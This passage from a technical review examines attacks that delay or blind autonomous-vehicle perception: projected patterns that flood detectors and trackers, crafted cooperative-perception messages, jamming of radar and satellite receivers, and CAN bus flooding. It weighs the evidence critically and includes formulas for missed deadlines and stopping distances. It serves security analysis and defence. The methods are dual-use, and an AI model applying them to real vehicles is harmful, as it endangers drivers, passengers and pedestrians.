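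SlowLiDAR (2023) got around this by using smooth approximations of the sorting step. It reports significantly slowing six lidar pipelines with changes that were hard to notice. However, the attack changed the point clouds in software, while an attacker on the street would have to produce the same false points through the scanner itself.

### Projecting patterns onto the street

An attacker can't alter the sky and doesn't own most of the surfaces in front of a vehicle, which limits where a physical attack can place its pattern. Daedalus included a version with printed patches, but its longest delay was 0.03 seconds, about the same as without an attack. Two teams have since projected patterns onto walls, signs and other vehicles, and both describe their attack as the first physical one of its kind.

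In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed projected patterns to fill the tracker's list. They targeted the tracker because detectors limit how many boxes they pass on, and an attacker with a projector can create far fewer phantoms than one with access to the digital image. They modelled how a projected pattern looks to a camera so that one precomputed pattern could work from different viewpoints. They tested the attack on two driving datasets and in real surroundings, using three sets of computer hardware. The average delay in the physical tests was 2.5 seconds, about ten times the delay from Phantom Sponges and nine times that from SlowTrack.

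SlowTrack tested its attack's consequences only in driving simulators, where the attack caused collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of cases on average, compared with 0% for the earlier attacks. Because the attack assumes control over the whole image, this result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do from the roadside.

DetStorm, an attack developed by Muller and colleagues, adjusts its projected pattern as the scene changes. The attacker films the surroundings, and software divides the picture into zones such as road, wall and car. The software then looks up a precomputed pattern for each kind of surface and combines the patterns into one image for the projector, on average about 29 times a second.

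The researchers carried out 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daylight, on a research vehicle with a human driver. The vehicle recorded camera footage while it drove, turned, parked and reversed. The researchers measured the delays later by replaying the footage through the perception software while the vehicle stood still, so the delays never affected its driving. Replaying the footage also let them test several computers on the same attacks.

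| Hardware | Ordinary delay | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.062 s | 1.79 s | 3 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 s | 0.175 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 s | 0.175 s | 0.56 s |

The paper's headline delay of 8.1 seconds comes from the Jetson Nano, a small embedded board. On the RTX 2080 Ti, which the vehicle carried, the longest delay was 3 seconds. The delays without an attack come from a public driving dataset rather than the same streets, so they are only a rough baseline. Across the experiments, tracking accounted for an average of 42% of the delay under attack and non-maximum suppression for 41%, leaving only 17% for the neural network.

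The attack also depends on the surroundings and the exact detector. The delay grew significantly only when at least half of the view consisted of surfaces that could take a projection, so the attack works much better on a street lined with buildings than in open country. A pattern computed for one size of YOLOv5 caused no delay on another size, although some of these patterns created a few phantom objects and many made the detector miss real ones.

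Muller and colleagues tested the consequences in CARLA, a driving simulator, using the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle approached a crossing blocked by a stopped car while an attacker projected patterns onto that car. Whenever the resulting delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera system failed to respond to the obstacle. In clear weather, the lidar detected the car at the last moment and the vehicle braked at about 8 metres per second squared, nearly twice the safe braking limit the paper cites. In rain, noise prevented the lidar from detecting the car, and the vehicle hit it every time.

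A different speed or distance would change the 0.27-second threshold. Even in this scenario, the average delay on the two fastest cards was below it, although their longest delays were about twice as long. The results suggest that a projector can delay a real camera system by seconds on some hardware and that, in simulation, a delay of a fraction of a second can be dangerous. Neither projector team tested the whole attack on a road, from the pattern on the wall to a vehicle reacting too late. Gu and colleagues found no full on-road deployment among the perception attacks they compared.

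### Messages from other vehicles

Some vehicles can exchange sensor information by radio, so one vehicle can detect a pedestrian that only another's sensors pick up. This is called cooperative perception. To save bandwidth, each vehicle usually sends a compressed map of features that its neural network has extracted from lidar data. The receiving vehicle merges these maps with its own, detects objects in the result, and removes duplicate detections with non-maximum suppression (NMS).

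*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacks the merged map. The attacker controls one of the participating vehicles and alters the features it sends so that the receiver's network proposes many separate, plausible-looking boxes. Because messages arrive with a delay, the attacker has to predict the victim's next map from the previous one. A crafted message can occupy the victim's perception for seconds, whereas jamming the radio would only make the victim fall back on its own sensors.

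The paper's abstract reports delays of over 3 seconds per frame, with 100% success on a "real-world vehicle testbed". The testbed was a vehicle's computer with an RTX 2080 Super graphics card. The team fed it a dataset from a simulator and emulated the sensors and the radio messages from other vehicles. The team counted an attack as successful on a frame if processing took longer than 1.5 seconds.

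Of the four algorithms tested on that computer, only CoAlign fully matches the claim. Its average time per frame rose from 0.05 to 4.08 seconds, and the attack succeeded on every frame. The other three averaged 2.98, 2.25 and 1.01 seconds, and the last of them passed the 1.5-second mark on only about 15% of frames. On an RTX 4090, a much faster card, the four averages were between 0.48 and 1.73 seconds. All of these delays would still be serious for a vehicle that normally finishes a frame in about 50 milliseconds or less.

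CoAlign took 4 seconds with only about 1,600 candidate boxes, whereas Groundswell's 19,000 boxes took 41 milliseconds. The research software for cooperative perception presumably compares its three-dimensional boxes much less efficiently, so better code might remove much of the delay without changing the algorithm.

The attack also reduced detection accuracy to zero, so it is not very stealthy. The team tried a defence called ROBOSAC, which runs perception repeatedly on different groups of vehicles to find the dishonest one. It restored much of the accuracy but made the delay worse. For one algorithm on the RTX 4090, the increase in processing time grew from 81 to 778 times the ordinary value, because the vehicle had to repeat a computation that was already slow.

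### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors have no NMS step to attack. Their developers train them to produce one box per object, so there are no duplicates to remove. Among these detectors, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 make predictions at thousands of fixed positions and RT-DETR always produces 300 predictions, so the amount of computation is the same whether the road is empty or full.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the whole pipeline. It computed patterns that make these detectors report many phantom objects spread across the image, then passed the detections to several trackers. Spreading the phantoms matters because boxes close together may merge into one track. The tests ran on a Jetson AGX Orin with digitally altered recordings of street scenes.

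Detection time stayed within 1% of normal in every test. Trackers took longer because their work still depends on how many detections they receive. The main test used one fixed pattern per detector, which could change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255. With the ByteTrack tracker, combined detection and tracking time rose by 47% for YOLOv10, 18% for YOLO26 and 9% for RT-DETR. No frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline, the time between images at 30 per second.

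That result doesn't hold for every tracker. BoT-SORT has an optional step that corrects for camera motion, which is slow regardless of the number of objects. With this step on, the pipeline missed some deadlines even under a weaker attack. The misses were due more to how little spare time the tracker left than to the strength of the attack.

The team also ran a stress test with changes of up to 32 steps. ByteTrack with YOLOv10 then took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. With two other trackers, OC-SORT and DeepOCSORT, processing took more than 13 times as long and every frame was late. But as in most of the earlier work, the attacker in these tests could alter the digital image directly and knew the detector's internals.

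None of the three detectors was consistently the safest. On quiet roads, RT-DETR's 300 predictions were the hardest to turn into large numbers of phantom objects. In crowded scenes, the attack made RT-DETR report so many objects that its tracker took 2.2 times as long as usual, the largest increase for any of the detectors in those scenes.

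## When does a slower model become a failed vehicle?

A vehicle can tolerate a large slowdown in one stage of perception if that stage is normally short and there is time to spare before the deadline. Gu and colleagues' survey lists six things that decide whether a slower model makes the whole system fail: the slowed stage's normal share of the total time, how far an attack can slow it compared with the spare time, whether existing limits cut the delay short, whether work piles up from one image to the next, whether other tasks share the hardware, and what the vehicle does with a late result. None of these can be determined from an amplification factor measured on the model alone.

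### From one stage to the whole pipeline

Suppose perception normally takes a total time T and its stages run one after another. One stage takes up a share f of that time, so it needs fT and the others need (1 − f)T. If an attack makes this stage A times as slow and leaves the others alone, the new total is

(1 − f)T + AfT = T × (1 + f(A − 1))

Dividing by T gives the end-to-end factor:

1 + f(A − 1)

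If a stage takes a tenth of a pipeline's total time, an attack that makes the stage take 11 times as long only doubles that total.

The formula also gives an estimate of f, the share of pipeline time that tracking normally takes. SlowTrack's average increases are 453.8 times for tracking, which corresponds to A − 1, and 28.4 times for the whole pipeline, which corresponds to f(A − 1). Dividing the second by the first suggests that f is about 6%.

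That estimate is rough because it divides one average by another. Dividing separately for each of the 24 cases that Ma and colleagues tested gives shares between 1.6% and 44%, averaging about 16%. The 6% is so low because FairMOT's results on one dataset dominate the tracking average, and tracking took only about 2% of the time in those tests. The division also attributes the whole delay to tracking, although the phantom boxes probably slow non-maximum suppression (NMS) a little too.

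Real pipelines can depart from the formula. If two stages run at the same time, slowing the shorter one adds no delay until it takes longer than the other. If an attack slows several stages that run in sequence, each adds its own f(A − 1). Some systems also choose which models to run based on what earlier ones find, so an attacker can influence the route an input takes. Gu and colleagues cite an example from *AESOP* (2026), an attack on pipelines of several models. Targeting the most vulnerable single model multiplied the number of operations by 117, while targeting the most computationally demanding route multiplied it by 2,407.

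### The slowdown needed to miss a deadline

The result is late if the new total exceeds the deadline D. Solving T × (1 + f(A − 1)) > D for A gives the slowdown an attacker needs:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose the whole computation normally takes T = 40 milliseconds, the deadline is D = 50 milliseconds, and the attacked stage takes a fraction f = 0.08 of the total time. The result is late if the attack makes the stage more than 1 + (D/T − 1)/f ≈ 4.1 times as slow. In milliseconds, the stage can grow from 3.2 to 13.2, because there are 10 to spare. If the stage took half of the total time, a slowdown of just over 1.5 times would be enough.

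These figures are illustrative, but they resemble those of a measured pipeline. On a Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack made tracking take about 43 times as long. With the values above, the formula predicts a total of about 174 milliseconds. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a 99th-percentile latency of 190.9 milliseconds for the whole pipeline under this attack, and every image missed a 50-millisecond deadline.

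An attack can also slow a model only so much, and if that maximum is below the threshold, further optimisation will not make the vehicle late. Gu and colleagues doubled the permitted change to each pixel from 16 steps to 32 in their TrackFlood tests. Detections per image from the YOLO26 detector rose only from 88 to 98, and total time with the ByteTrack tracker stayed at about 3.1 times normal. YOLOv10's detections rose from 65 to 238, and it slowed further.

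Whether a slowdown counts as a failure depends heavily on the deadline chosen. The standard levels of driving automation don't set one for perception, and the time available depends on the vehicle's speed, sensors, braking distance and planning software. *TrackShield* gives 33 to 100 milliseconds per image as a common range. Under the Groundswell attack, a detector took 41.4 milliseconds, which missed the 30-millisecond deadline the attack's developers chose but would take up less than half of a 100-millisecond one.

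### A re-evaluation of the NMS attacks

Monteuuis and colleagues built an evaluation framework called EVADE to check whether published attacks on NMS work in realistic deployments. Their paper, *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), concludes that the attacks don't produce the claimed slowdowns and are "just fantasy" in their current form.

Gu and colleagues report that EVADE tested the four NMS attacks with public code (Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges) on 7 hardware platforms and 15 YOLO detectors, using three datasets of ordinary images. The attacks failed when the victim used another version or size of YOLO. The two attacks that use a single precomputed pattern also failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. An attacker would therefore need to know the exact detector and have images much like those the vehicle will see. The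 attacks still worked after the detector was converted to other file formats, and Overload still worked after a common form of compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely.

NMS attacks cannot make NMS miss deadlines of 100 to 500 milliseconds when it runs on a graphics processor, because the detector limits how many candidate boxes it passes to NMS, and a graphics processor can handle the maximum in time. On an ordinary processor, the outcome depends on the detector. YOLOv5 passes on up to 25,000 boxes, enough for NMS to take 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 passes on up to 8,000, which keeps NMS under 500 milliseconds.

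Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every platform. For the hardware finding, they timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with the deadlines. For the attacks themselves, they counted the boxes left after NMS, which indicates how much work reaches the next stage but not how long NMS took. (A tight limit on those boxes removed nearly all the phantoms, though it would also discard real objects in dense traffic.)

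The study also covered only one family of detectors and did not measure the delay that phantoms cause in a tracker. It left out the projector attack DetStorm because its code was not public. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they did not test this.

Some evidence suggests that a graphics processor doesn't remove the problem completely. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) traces part of the NMS bottleneck to data transfer between the graphics processor and the main processor. Gu and colleagues report from the same work that a detector under attack processed only 13 images a second. That is about 77 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes 30 images a second but still within EVADE's shortest deadline.

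EVADE is good evidence that an attacker who targets only NMS will rarely delay a well-equipped vehicle by a tenth of a second or more. Calling such an attack a "fantasy" goes too far for vehicles that have tighter deadlines or run NMS on a slow processor. EVADE also provides little evidence about attacks that overload the tracker.

### Work that piles up

The formulas describe a single image, but a tracker carries work over from one image to the next. As SlowTrack adds phantom tracks, A grows with every image until the list of tracks stops growing. An attack can therefore begin well below the threshold and cross it a second later.

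Images can also pile up. Suppose a camera takes 20 images a second and an attack makes each one take 175 milliseconds to process. One second of footage then needs 3.5 seconds of processing. If the software handles every image in order, its backlog grows by 2.5 seconds of processing for each second the attack lasts. After the attack ends, the vehicle keeps acting on old images until the software catches up.

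Most designers would avoid this by discarding old images and processing only the newest. The delay then stops growing, but the software processes fewer than 6 of the 20 images each second. This makes tracking harder, since a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second moves about 90 centimetres between processed images instead of 25. Phantoms may also last longer. A tracker that drops a lost object after 30 processed images would normally take 1.5 seconds to do so, but at this pace it would take more than 5.

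Other limits also trade delay for lost data. Gu and colleagues report that the *AESOP* tests covered three defences: processing inputs in batches, limiting the number waiting, and dropping results with low confidence. The pipeline either became far too slow or discarded 96.7% of its data. Timing only the images that got through might reveal no problem, so an experimenter also has to count the discarded ones.

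Shared hardware can spread the delay further. In the TrackFlood tests, the detector ran on the graphics processor and the tracker on the main processor. If a vehicle's planner also ran on the main processor, an overloaded tracker could slow the planner too, and the formula for one slowed stage would underestimate the total delay.

### From delay to distance

In Ma and colleagues' physical tests of SlowPerception, the delay averaged 2.5 seconds. A vehicle that keeps moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) covers about 35 metres in that time.

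The vehicle then still has to brake. Its total stopping distance is

vt + v² / (2b)

where v is its speed, t the delay and b the rate at which it brakes. Say a car has stopped 50 metres ahead. At 50 km/h and with a delay of 2.5 seconds, a vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres and hits the car. If it brakes at 8, it needs about 47 metres and stops just short. Without the delay, it would need 24 metres or 12.

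This calculation assumes that the vehicle detects the stopped car only when the delayed result arrives. If it had detected the car before the attack began, it might already be braking. The delay is most dangerous when something changes before the next result arrives, such as when a pedestrian steps out or the car in front brakes.

### Old data, braking or handing over

The distance also depends on whether the vehicle's software detects that its information is late. The software can time-stamp each result and estimate where other road users have moved since. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included such a prediction step in a closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's late reactions changed what its simulated cameras recorded next.

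Researchers linked a driving simulator, a traffic simulator and the vehicle's perception, prediction and control software. The detector, Pix2Seq, lists objects one at a time until it produces an end signal, much as a language model writes a sentence. The attack delayed that signal, which raised processing time from about 0.1 to 3 seconds. They found that this endangered both the vehicle and other traffic, and that the attacker had to choose when to start the attack as well as how long the delay should be.

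The prediction step assumed that other vehicles keep a constant speed, so it could compensate for a short delay much better than for a long one. If the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the estimate of its position is wrong by 2 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, but by 18 metres after 3 seconds, because the error grows with the square of the delay.

Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to real traffic. Chen and colleagues turned off emergency collision avoidance in the other vehicles, which makes crashes more likely. They also used Pix2Seq, an unusual choice of detector, and the attack on its end signal wouldn't work on a detector that examines a fixed number of positions.

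A vehicle can instead brake when a result is overdue. With a 0.2-second timer, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres before it begins to react, even if the result would have taken 2.5 seconds. Gu and colleagues note that a safe-stop policy would turn such a delay into a loss of availability instead of a collision. The attacker would still have stopped the vehicle, possibly in an unsafe place.

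Handing control to a person works only if someone is ready to drive. A driver who is watching the road may react quickly, but one who has stopped watching must first work out what is happening while the vehicle keeps moving. A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to take over, and its remote assistants aren't a substitute for a driver in an emergency.

### How much weight can the crash rates bear?

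In simulation, Ma and colleagues measured a 95% crash rate for SlowTrack, the best-known evidence that latency attacks cause accidents. That rate depends on which delays they injected into Apollo's software and how Apollo responded to them. The table lists their crash rates, averaged over the two scenarios, alongside the average delays they measured on an RTX 2080 Ti with one dataset. Each rate comes from 20 runs.

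| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms, 15% | 411 ms, 35% | 1,082 ms, 95% |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 20% | 914 ms, 40% | 1,731 ms, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0% | 427 ms, 40% | 621 ms, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 45% | 3,195 ms, 50% | 4,101 ms, 100% |

For any one tracker, longer delays are associated with more crashes, but this doesn't always hold when comparing different trackers. A delay of 621 milliseconds with one tracker is associated with a crash rate of 85%, while a delay of 2,460 milliseconds with another is associated with a rate of 45%. This suggests that the length of the delay is not the only cause of the crashes.

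Chance could explain part of the difference because there were so few runs, and an average doesn't show how a delay varies from image to image. The injected delays may also differ from the ones in the table, since Ma and colleagues write that they based the injected delays on SORT's timings, yet they report separate crash rates for all four trackers. The figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely a crash is at a given delay.

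Apollo often crashed when its camera results were late by half a second or more in two scenarios that it otherwise always completed safely. Both scenarios required a prompt reaction, and the same delays might have done no harm on an empty road.

A crash on a real road would require more than the simulation tested. The attacker's pattern would have to reach the camera and work on the specific detector the vehicle uses. The vehicle would then have to keep driving on old information without another sensor detecting the danger in time. The 95% crash rate applies only to runs in which the delay had already happened. To estimate how often an attack would cause a crash, that rate would have to be multiplied by the chance of causing the delay on a real street, which nobody has measured.

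## How can a vehicle lose its sensors, position or communications?

A vehicle's software can run on time and still lack the data it needs, because a sensor has stopped working or a message hasn't arrived. An attacker can cause this from outside by jamming a receiver, or with access to a network, by sending so many messages that the important ones arrive late.

### Signal and noise

A sensor has to pick out a wanted signal, such as a radar echo or a satellite's transmission, from background noise. Jamming adds interference to that noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

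SNR = S / (N + J)

where S is the power of the wanted signal, N the ordinary noise and J the interference that reaches the receiver. Suppose S is 10 units, N is 1 and the receiver needs a ratio of at least 4. It normally has a ratio of 10, and it fails once J exceeds 1.5, which is still much weaker than the signal itself.

Satellite signals are easy to jam because they come from far away. Received radio power falls with the square of distance, and GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A transmitter one kilometre from the receiver is about 20,000 times closer, so at equal power its signal would arrive about 400 million times as strong. Receivers offset only part of this disadvantage by searching for a known code in the noise.

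Radar is vulnerable to jamming because its signal has to make a round trip. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the object, while interference sent from the object's position travels only one way and weakens with the square. At twice the distance, the echo is a sixteenth as strong and the interference is a quarter as strong. A jammed radar therefore tends to lose distant objects first.

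Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed satellite receiver usually reports no position, whereas a spoofed one reports a wrong position. Kassas points out in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed receiver can appear to be working normally. Spoofing is thus an attack on integrity, but it can also cause a loss of availability, since a vehicle that detects the deception has to stop using the receiver.

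### What each sensor loses

| Sensor | How an attacker can block it | What the vehicle loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dazzle it or cover the lens | Traffic lights, signs and lane markings in that view | Distances from lidar and radar |
| Laser scanner (lidar) | Swamp the returning light pulses | Precise shapes and distances in the affected direction | Other directions, cameras, radar |
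| Radar | Drown the echoes in radio interference | Distance and speed of other vehicles, including in fog | Cameras and lidar, if the weather is clear |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Drown the echoes in sound | Nearby obstacles when parking | Cameras |
| Satellite receiver | Drown the satellites' signals | Position on the globe and precise time | Inertial and wheel sensors, a stored map |

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on real sensors. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu attacked ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras, partly on a stationary Tesla Model S. Jamming the radar made the object ahead disappear from the car's display, and ultrasonic noise also hid nearby obstacles. In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin, Kim and colleagues shone strong light at a lidar that was common in research vehicles, and the lidar stopped detecting anything in the direction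 of the light.

The disappearance of objects from a jammed sensor's readings is the worrying result, because the software may then treat the road as empty. If the sensor reports a fault instead, the vehicle can slow down or rely on its other sensors. These tests are old, though, and took place at short range under controlled conditions. They show that the sensors could fail this way, but provide little evidence of how often an attacker could blind a current vehicle in traffic.

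### Satellite positioning in 2025 and 2026

Satellite positioning is the only sensor in the table that people already jam every day on a large scale, mostly because of war. Militaries jam satellite signals to stop drones, and the interference spreads to civilian ships and aircraft nearby. On 3 July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the fourth revision of its safety bulletin on the problem, citing increasingly severe and sophisticated incidents.

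Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported to the International Civil Aviation Organization that interference with GNSS (GPS and similar satellite navigation systems) disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the region between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, it disrupted more than 27% of all flights there. Latvia has since recorded a tentative improvement, but incidents remain well above their level before 2022, according to bb.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026).

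At sea, ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships within a day. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that some ships' systems placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant, a result of spoofing. By the third quarter of 2026, the shipping-intelligence company Windward counted 5,131 jamming incidents a day and 124,235 affected vessels, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The number of affected vessels had risen by 11.7% since the previous quarter, and the number of incidents by only 0.9%.

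Different companies produced the figures of 10,000 and 124,000 affected ships and may define an affected ship differently, so the gap is not reliable evidence of a twelvefold increase. Counts that rely on pilots' reports are probably far too low. According to workshop slides from ICAO (2026), pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the events that monitoring systems detected between December 2025 and May 2026.

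Comparable figures for road vehicles are hard to find, partly because ships and aircraft broadcast their positions and cars generally don't. The aviation record is still useful because it shows that losing a signal does not always mean losing a service. According to EASA, aircraft can operate safely without satellite positioning, but disruptions reduce resilience and continuity of operations. Aircraft have other ways to navigate, and whether a car does depends on its other sensors and its map.

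### Driving through a gap

Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, so radio interference can't drown them. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed and adds up the speeds to get position, a method called dead reckoning. Any error in the measurements accumulates too. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount β, then after t seconds

position error = ½βt²

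With an illustrative β of 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An error in the measured rotation can be worse, because it gradually tilts the software's estimate of which way is down. Part of gravity then looks like acceleration, and the position error grows with the cube of time.

Wheel sensors help over short distances because their error grows with distance travelled. If they overestimate distance by 1%, the estimated position of a vehicle at 50 km/h is off by about 8 metres after a minute. Heading errors matter more for staying in a lane, since an error of one degree puts the estimated position 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres.

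Map matching stops these errors from accumulating. The software compares a detailed stored map with the kerbs, poles and lane markings that the vehicle's cameras and lidar detect, then corrects its estimate. If it can correct both position and speed every five seconds, the β above adds only about 12 centimetres of position error between corrections. A vehicle that already has a rough position may then have little need for satellites.

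The method needs distinctive surroundings. In a long tunnel, the vehicle can still use lane markings to find its side-to-side position, but the walls look much the same throughout, so the error in its position along the road keeps growing. The method also needs working cameras or lidar, so an attacker who blinds those as well removes the correction. Hunt reports that interference events in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours, and no car's inertial sensors could bridge that on their own. Kassas proposes using other radio signals, such as those from communications satellites, as a further backup.

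### Flooding inside the vehicle

A vehicle's computers exchange short messages over shared wires. The most common network, the Controller Area Network (CAN), carries one message at a time. When several computers start to send at once, the message with the highest priority goes first, so a braking message doesn't wait behind one about the windows. But basic CAN has no way to verify who sent a message. An attacker who controls one computer can keep sending high-priority messages and hold up all the others.

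Suppose ordinary messages need 40% of the network's time. If false high-priority messages take up 50%, everything still gets through, with longer waits. If they take up 70%, only 30% is left, and lower-priority messages pile up until the computers discard them. Sending high-priority messages first protects urgent messages in normal use, but during this attack it means that functions relying on the lowest-priority messages fail first.

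Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured how late and missing data affect a small robot vehicle that follows a track with a single camera. They assumed the attacker had already broken into its software. They ran ten trials of each attack, and in each trial the vehicle drove normally for five seconds and under attack for eight. The table compares two availability attacks with two attacks meant to make the vehicle steer wrongly. Steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, in the vehicle's own steering units.

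| Attack | Fall in frame rate | Increase in processing time | Steering deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.018 |
| Delaying images | 75.4% | 1,317% | 0.067 |
| Dropping images | 74.8% | 25.3% | 0.083 |
| Altering images before the model receives them | 68.5% | 3,360% | 0.419 |
| Replacing the steering command | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.723 |

Losing three quarters of its images hardly changed how the vehicle steered, but at 1 to 2 metres a second it needed few of them. If the rate fell from 30 images a second to about 7.5, the vehicle moved 13 to 27 centimetres between images, whereas a car at 50 km/h would move 1.85 metres. Steering deviation is also a poor measure of delay, because a vehicle that repeats an old command can stay close to its average steering while it drifts off the track. The experiment didn't measure the vehicle's path.

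The paper marks the increase in processing time under the delay attack as highly significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1,104% to 3,738%, so the effect is very uncertain. The image-altering attack was meant to produce wrong answers, but it also delayed them because the attack software computed each altered image on the vehicle's own processor.

Nguyen and colleagues report that in about 2% of trials, dropped images caused a timeout and the vehicle's emergency routine took over. They ran ten trials per attack, which can't produce that percentage, so it is unclear which trials they counted. They tested no defences.

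### Late messages between vehicles

Some vehicles also exchange messages by radio, either directly or through roadside units, which are fixed radio stations that pass messages on. A jammer cuts such a link at once, and a vehicle can detect the silence. A flood of traffic at a roadside unit may instead leave the link working while genuine messages queue behind false ones. The information a vehicle then receives is authentic but old. (CP-FREEZER instead slows the software that reads the messages.)

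*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a real electric car with computer-controlled steering and brakes. The car followed a simulated lead car along a 230-metre test lane and received information about the lead car's movements through a roadside unit. The researchers first flooded the real radio equipment and recorded delays of roughly 0.1 to 2 seconds. They then injected delays based on those recordings into the driving tests, so that every controller faced the same conditions.

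The study compared three controllers. With status sharing, the lead car sends its current position, speed and acceleration, and the follower treats that acceleration as constant. With intention sharing, the lead car sends its planned movements for the next 16 seconds, so a message that arrives two seconds late still contains a plan for the present. The third controller also uses each message's time stamp to skip the part of the plan that has already passed. If the whole plan has passed, it treats the lead car as stopped.

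Each controller was tested in 13 attack scenarios with two vehicles in the line and 13 with three. The ranges below are changes relative to the same controller without an attack.

| Controller | Speed-tracking error | Control effort | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | −9.3% to +92.9% | +12.6% to +101.6% | 7 with two vehicles, 7 with three |
| Intention sharing | +0.01% to +4.8% | +2.5% to +76.0% | None |
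| Intention sharing with time stamps | −14.8% to +1.3% | +9.0% to +109.4% | None |

The test recorded a collision whenever the gap to the simulated car fell below a minimum, which happened at delays above about one second. Correcting for the delay prevented no more collisions than plain intention sharing did, and in the worst case it made the car accelerate and brake harder.

Intention sharing works as long as the lead car keeps to its plan. If a child runs into the road and the lead car brakes, the plan it has already sent is wrong. With a two-second delay, a follower at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres before it receives the new one. Gupta and colleagues say they did not test emergency manoeuvres or complete loss of communication. Because the lead car was simulated, the follower could not detect it by radar. A real vehicle could use its own sensors to detect the car in front braking, so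 the collision counts probably overstate the danger to a vehicle that does.

The time stamps also depend on clocks that the researchers synchronised by satellite, so a jammer could in principle undermine the third controller. This would take a while, because a quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by only 72 milliseconds an hour.

### How much interruption can a controller survive?

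Control theory can say how often a link may fail before the vehicle becomes unstable. Take the simplest case, a single error such as distance from the middle of the lane. While the link is up, the controller corrects the error and it shrinks at rate b. While the link is down, the error grows at rate a. If the link is down for a fraction p of the time, then after t seconds

error(t) = error(0) × e^((ap − b(1 − p))t)

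The error shrinks in the long run if ap is smaller than b(1 − p), which means

p < b / (a + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 2 per second, the limit is 2/2.5 = 0.8. If the link is down 70% of the time, the exponent is −0.25 and the error halves about every 2.8 seconds. If it is down 90% of the time, the exponent is +0.25 and the error doubles about every 2.8 seconds.

De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, prove a general version for linear systems with many interacting variables. An attacker can cut the link in both directions, and while it is down the vehicle keeps applying the last command it received. Over any period of length t, two bounds limit the attack:

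number of interruptions ≤ η + t/τ

total time down ≤ κ + t/T

Here τ is roughly the average time between interruptions and 1/T the long-run fraction of time the link is down. The constants η and κ allow for bursts. The system stays stable if

Δ/τ + 1/T < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

where Δ is the longest wait between attempts to send while the link is down, and ω₁ and ω₂ play the parts of b and a. Stable here means that the error settles within a range set by outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

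The term Δ/τ accounts for the time lost when the link recovers just after a failed attempt, since the controller may wait up to Δ before it tries again. Many short interruptions are therefore worse than a few long ones with the same total duration. In the example, a controller that retries every 0.1 seconds and suffers one interruption a second on average has Δ/τ = 0.1, which lowers the limit on the link's downtime from 80% to 70%. With five interruptions a second, the limit falls to 30%. Retrying more often during an attack raises the limit.

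The theorem's limit on downtime is conservative. For a simulated two-variable system, the guaranteed limit was about 3% downtime with one controller and about 10% with another. With the second controller, the system stayed under control in a simulation where the link was down about 42% of the time. A vehicle whose downtime exceeds the theorem's limit may therefore still be stable, and engineers would have to test it to find where it fails.

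The theorem assumes very little about how the attacker behaves. Models of ordinary network faults treat lost messages as random. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, reject that assumption because it ignores an attacker's intelligence. In the 2015 version, the attacker may know the vehicle's dynamics and its controller, and may change tactics during the attack. The theorem limits only how often and for how long the attacker can cut the link. De Persis and Tesi justify this limit by noting that anti-jamming techniques make some attacks fail, but the theorem doesn't ensure that a real jammer will switch off. They also leave out delays, so the theorem doesn't cover a flooded roadside unit whose messages arrive two seconds late.

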